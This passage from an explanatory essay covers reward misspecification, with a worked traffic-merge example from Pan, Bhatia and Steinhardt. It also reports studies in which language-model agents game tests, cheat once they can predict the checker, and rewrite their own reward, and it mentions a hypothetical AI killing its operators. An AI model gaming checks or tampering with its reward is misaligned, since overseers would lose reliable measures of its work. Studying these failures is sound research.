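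Yudkowsky recognises that real tests can be too expensive. He writes that nobody could afford a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, so a system that managed it would have to carry over abilities from cheaper training. Feedback from reality cannot make the abilities reliable for such tasks, so the argument rests on his claim that competent thinking has a simple core. The robotics cases hardly test that claim, because their policies control one machine on a few tasks. A system that reasons about its own mistakes might notice a simulator error that a walking policy never could. Yudkowsky worries more about tests that the operators don't survive. If a powerful system with bad goals kills them at the first opportunity, nobody is left to learn from the failure and correct it.

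### Failed assumptions outside the simulator

Krakovna and colleagues argue that systems operating in the real world can have their own equivalent of simulator exploits. In their view, the deeper fault in the sliding walker was a failed abstraction, in which the designers assumed something false about the environment and the learner exploited the difference. They imagine a system that manages road traffic, whose designers assume, perhaps without ever thinking about it, that the routing software has no bugs or security holes. A capable enough system could find any that exist and exploit them.

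In that example, real-world feedback doesn't correct the exploit, because the security hole is real. The walker's slide fails on a real floor, but an intrusion into real routing software succeeds. The Interconnects essay described this lack of protection for software agents.

Thompson's evolved circuit is a small physical example. It depended on cells with no wired path to its output. The designers' assumption that unconnected cells don't affect each other was false on the real chip, so the circuit kept its score.

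Krakovna and colleagues describe another assumption, that an agent can't change its own task, which holds when the reward is calculated outside a sealed simulation. In the real world, the reward is a number on a computer or a person's opinion, and an agent might influence either. A traffic system could earn high ratings by giving good directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easy to reach. Krakovna and colleagues ask whether anyone can design agents that correct false assumptions instead of exploiting them. Robotics offers only partial answers. The overlap check in peg insertion and the uncertainty penalties in learned simulators make a learner give less weight to certain results, but the designers must know or estimate where the errors are.

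### Do more capable learners exploit more?

If greater capability corrected the problem by itself, stronger learners should rely less on simulator errors. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested a related question using nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a flawed reward, called the proxy, then measured the reward they cared about. They varied the agents' strength mainly by changing the size of their neural networks, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand.

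Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it dropped suddenly at a certain network size, when the agent switched strategies. In one traffic task, the true aim was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped it permanently on the ramp.

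In a simple version, ten cars are on the highway, one is waiting to join, and each travels 3 kilometres. If the car merges, all eleven drive at 25 metres per second and arrive after 120 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other ten drive at 30 metres per second, and the average speed of the eleven cars rises from 25 to 27.3 metres per second. The ten arrive after 100 seconds, but if the eleventh waits an hour before making the same drive, the average journey time rises from 120 to about 427 seconds. A real road would produce the same result, so no physical test would reveal the mistake.

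Most of the proxies correlated strongly and positively with the true reward, so they were not obviously bad, much as Robometer passed its standard accuracy test. Pan and colleagues also found one simulator exploit. When they rewarded the plane in Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible, some agents used a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game went on. Stronger agents otherwise played that version better by both measures, so more capability did not always do harm. All of this was in simulation, with flaws that the researchers had chosen.

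Recent studies have examined the same question in language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) rebuilt simple test worlds in text and concluded that exploiting the reward is a structural consequence of training capable models on proxies, rather than of particular training choices. In a programming environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that models began to cheat visibly only above a certain size, and only once they could predict what the automatic checker would accept. This resembles the sudden changes Pan and colleagues saw. A review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), is more cautious, rating the support from two studies of reward hacking as consistent but weak. In one, by Denison and colleagues (2024), models went from simple cheating to rewriting their own reward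 in fewer than 1% of cases. Their training may not have resembled normal practice, but further training did not remove the behaviour.

*SpecBench* (2026) found evidence to the contrary. It gave programming agents tests that they could check their work against, then scored them on hidden tests. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden ones, but even the strongest did worse. The paper measured strength with a general knowledge exam, which it calls coarse.

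These results may be compatible. In *SpecBench*, a correct program passes the visible tests as well as a makeshift one does, so a model that can write the correct program has no need to cheat. In the traffic task, merging honestly always scores lower than blocking the ramp, and a stronger agent is more likely to discover this. The outcome then depends on whether the best honest behaviour can score as well as the best exploit. Simulator errors that add energy or speed resemble the traffic task. The cheetah's cartwheel scored about five times as much as a good run, so the reward favoured cartwheeling even for a better learner.
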